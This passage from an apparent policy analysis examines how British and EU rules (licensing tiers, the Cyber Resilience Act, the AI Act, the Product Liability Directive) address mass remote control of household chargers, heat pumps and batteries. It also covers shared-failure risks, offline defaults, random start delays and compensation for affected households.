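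A bigger gap is that DESNZ intends to exempt manufacturers that schedule appliances purely for the owner's benefit from both the licence and the upper tier of the cyber security rules. Any size limit on the licence exemption would therefore need to apply to the cyber security exemption too.

An August proposal from the UK government included a possible ban on essential services buying equipment from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). This ban would not by itself stop households from buying chargers from the same vendors.

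### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers internet-connected chargers, home batteries and heat pumps, and the manufacturer's servers if the product needs them to work. Cars have separate rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security.

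The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings, fix weaknesses, and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Products already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, but the reporting duty still covers them.

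The Act partly fills the gap in the British tiers by making manufacturers responsible for their updates. But it mainly covers security, and a secure update could still set every charger to start at midnight.

The EU's AI Act is less likely to apply to household scheduling. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A program that moves a car's charging to cheaper hours is meant to save money, so it is probably not a safety component, and a simple timer doesn't count as AI under the Act.

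A network operator's AI system that cuts demand to stop a transformer from overheating would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act. An aggregator's platform that sells emergency reserves is harder to classify. The Act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety, and the failure of a very large platform could do that. If the platform counted as high-risk, its provider would have to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

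### Many agents with one weak point

Household energy agents can prevent any single company from switching everyone's appliances, as their supporters argue, but only if each home makes its own decisions and the agents don't depend on the same things.

Suppose 300,000 homes each have a 7.4 kW charger with a car plugged in. If ten licensed companies control 30,000 chargers each, a fault at one company can switch at most 222 MW. If every home has its own agent but half the agents rent the same language model, a faulty update to that model could affect 150,000 homes and 1,110 MW. If the ten companies all rent the same scheduling platform, one fault could reach all 2,220 MW.

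The number of companies or agents is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A better measure would be an estimate of the largest demand that any one failure could switch. The 300 MW threshold partly reflects this, because it also applies to intermediaries authorised to process or alter control signals. A shared platform that schedules charging for the ten companies would be in the upper tier even though each company is too small to be. The upper tier would not include a shared price feed, or an AI company whose model only advised a program in the home.

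Licensed control is easier to oversee because Ofgem can inspect a few dozen companies, but not 300,000 homes. Ofgem could still ask the suppliers of widely used models and feeds how many homes depend on them. A fixed program in each home that checks the agent's schedule would also help, though it can't detect that 150,000 other agents have chosen the same half hour.

Limits from network operators are safer in one respect, because a false limit has a limited effect. Germany guarantees each charger 4.2 kW, so an operator's mistaken order could cut a 7.4 kW charger by at most 3.2 kW and could never switch it on. Household consent offers less protection. A family can use an override to turn its heating back on, but if thousands of cars start charging by mistake at two in the morning, most of the people who could stop them will be asleep.

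### When an appliance loses contact

The government factsheet *Large load controllers* describes a hypothetical attack on a company that controls 500 MW. Malware disables the company's systems, demand suddenly drops, and NESO's automatic services have to stop the frequency from rising too far. But whether demand drops after the control system fails depends on what the appliances do without it.

Suppose the commuter's car is due to start charging at 03:00 and the company's servers fail at 23:00. The table lists four things the charger could do, and what would happen if 100,000 chargers in that position did the same.

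| What the charger does | The commuter's car | 100,000 chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a new command | Gets no charge | Draw nothing |
| Starts at once | Ready at about 01:02 | Add 740 MW immediately |
| Follows its last valid schedule | Ready at about 05:02 | Charge as the company planned |
| Picks a random start that meets the deadline | Ready by 07:00 | Draw about 250 MW for much of the night |

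Following the last schedule is best if the charger has stored one and the schedule isn't the problem. Starting at a random time is a good backup because it gets every car ready while spreading out demand. Britain's draft appliance regulations would require new chargers to work offline, but the chargers should also avoid all starting at once.

Other appliances need different defaults. A heat pump should return to the household's normal temperature settings, and a home battery should stop selling power before it uses up the household's reserve. When the connection comes back, the company should restore control gradually, because sending new schedules to thousands of appliances at once could cause another sudden change.

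### Limiting the speed of a mistake

A random delay in the charger also gives a company time to cancel a wrong command. If a company mistakenly told 243,000 chargers to start, and each waited a random time of up to ten minutes, only about 360 MW of charging would have started by the time the company cancelled the command two minutes later.

This works only if the delay still applies when a company sends the command, and Britain's existing rules don't seem to guarantee that. The charger could enforce a minimum delay that nobody can remove remotely.

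Some services need a fast response. In early 2025, NESO was buying about 2,000 MW of automatic response at a time to keep the frequency stable, and a ten-minute delay would make an appliance useless for that. Companies could register the appliances they use for fast services and accept the delay on the others, since most cars waiting for cheap electricity don't need to start charging within a second.

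### Who pays when a household is harmed

A British driver's right to compensation for an uncharged car may depend on what went wrong. General consumer law requires companies to provide services with reasonable care and skill. A company that released an untested update would have trouble meeting that standard, but one whose well-run cloud provider failed might have a good defence, even if the driver lost a day's pay as a result.

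The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective update shuts down the heating and the pipes burst, the household can claim for the damage without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It can't use the directive to claim for a missed shift, because that is a purely financial loss. The directive also doesn't cover free software that a hobbyist shares outside any business, so a household that runs such an agent may have to bear the loss itself.

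A fixed payment would be simpler for small losses. A company could owe the driver, say, £50 whenever its systems or suppliers left the car short of the agreed charge. That would also give companies a reason to choose reliable suppliers and build good local defaults. But if one fault affected 20,000 cars, the company would owe £1 million, which could bankrupt a start-up. Ofgem would therefore need to check that companies have enough insurance or capital to pay.

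Neighbours who lose power because of a company's mistake are in the weakest position, since they have no contract with it and may never find out which company was responsible. The company might not tell them. Business Quarter says the bill would require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to notify affected customers of an incident, but it does not list load controllers. Large load controllers will have to report significant incidents to Ofgem, which could publish the cause of any that cut off people's power.
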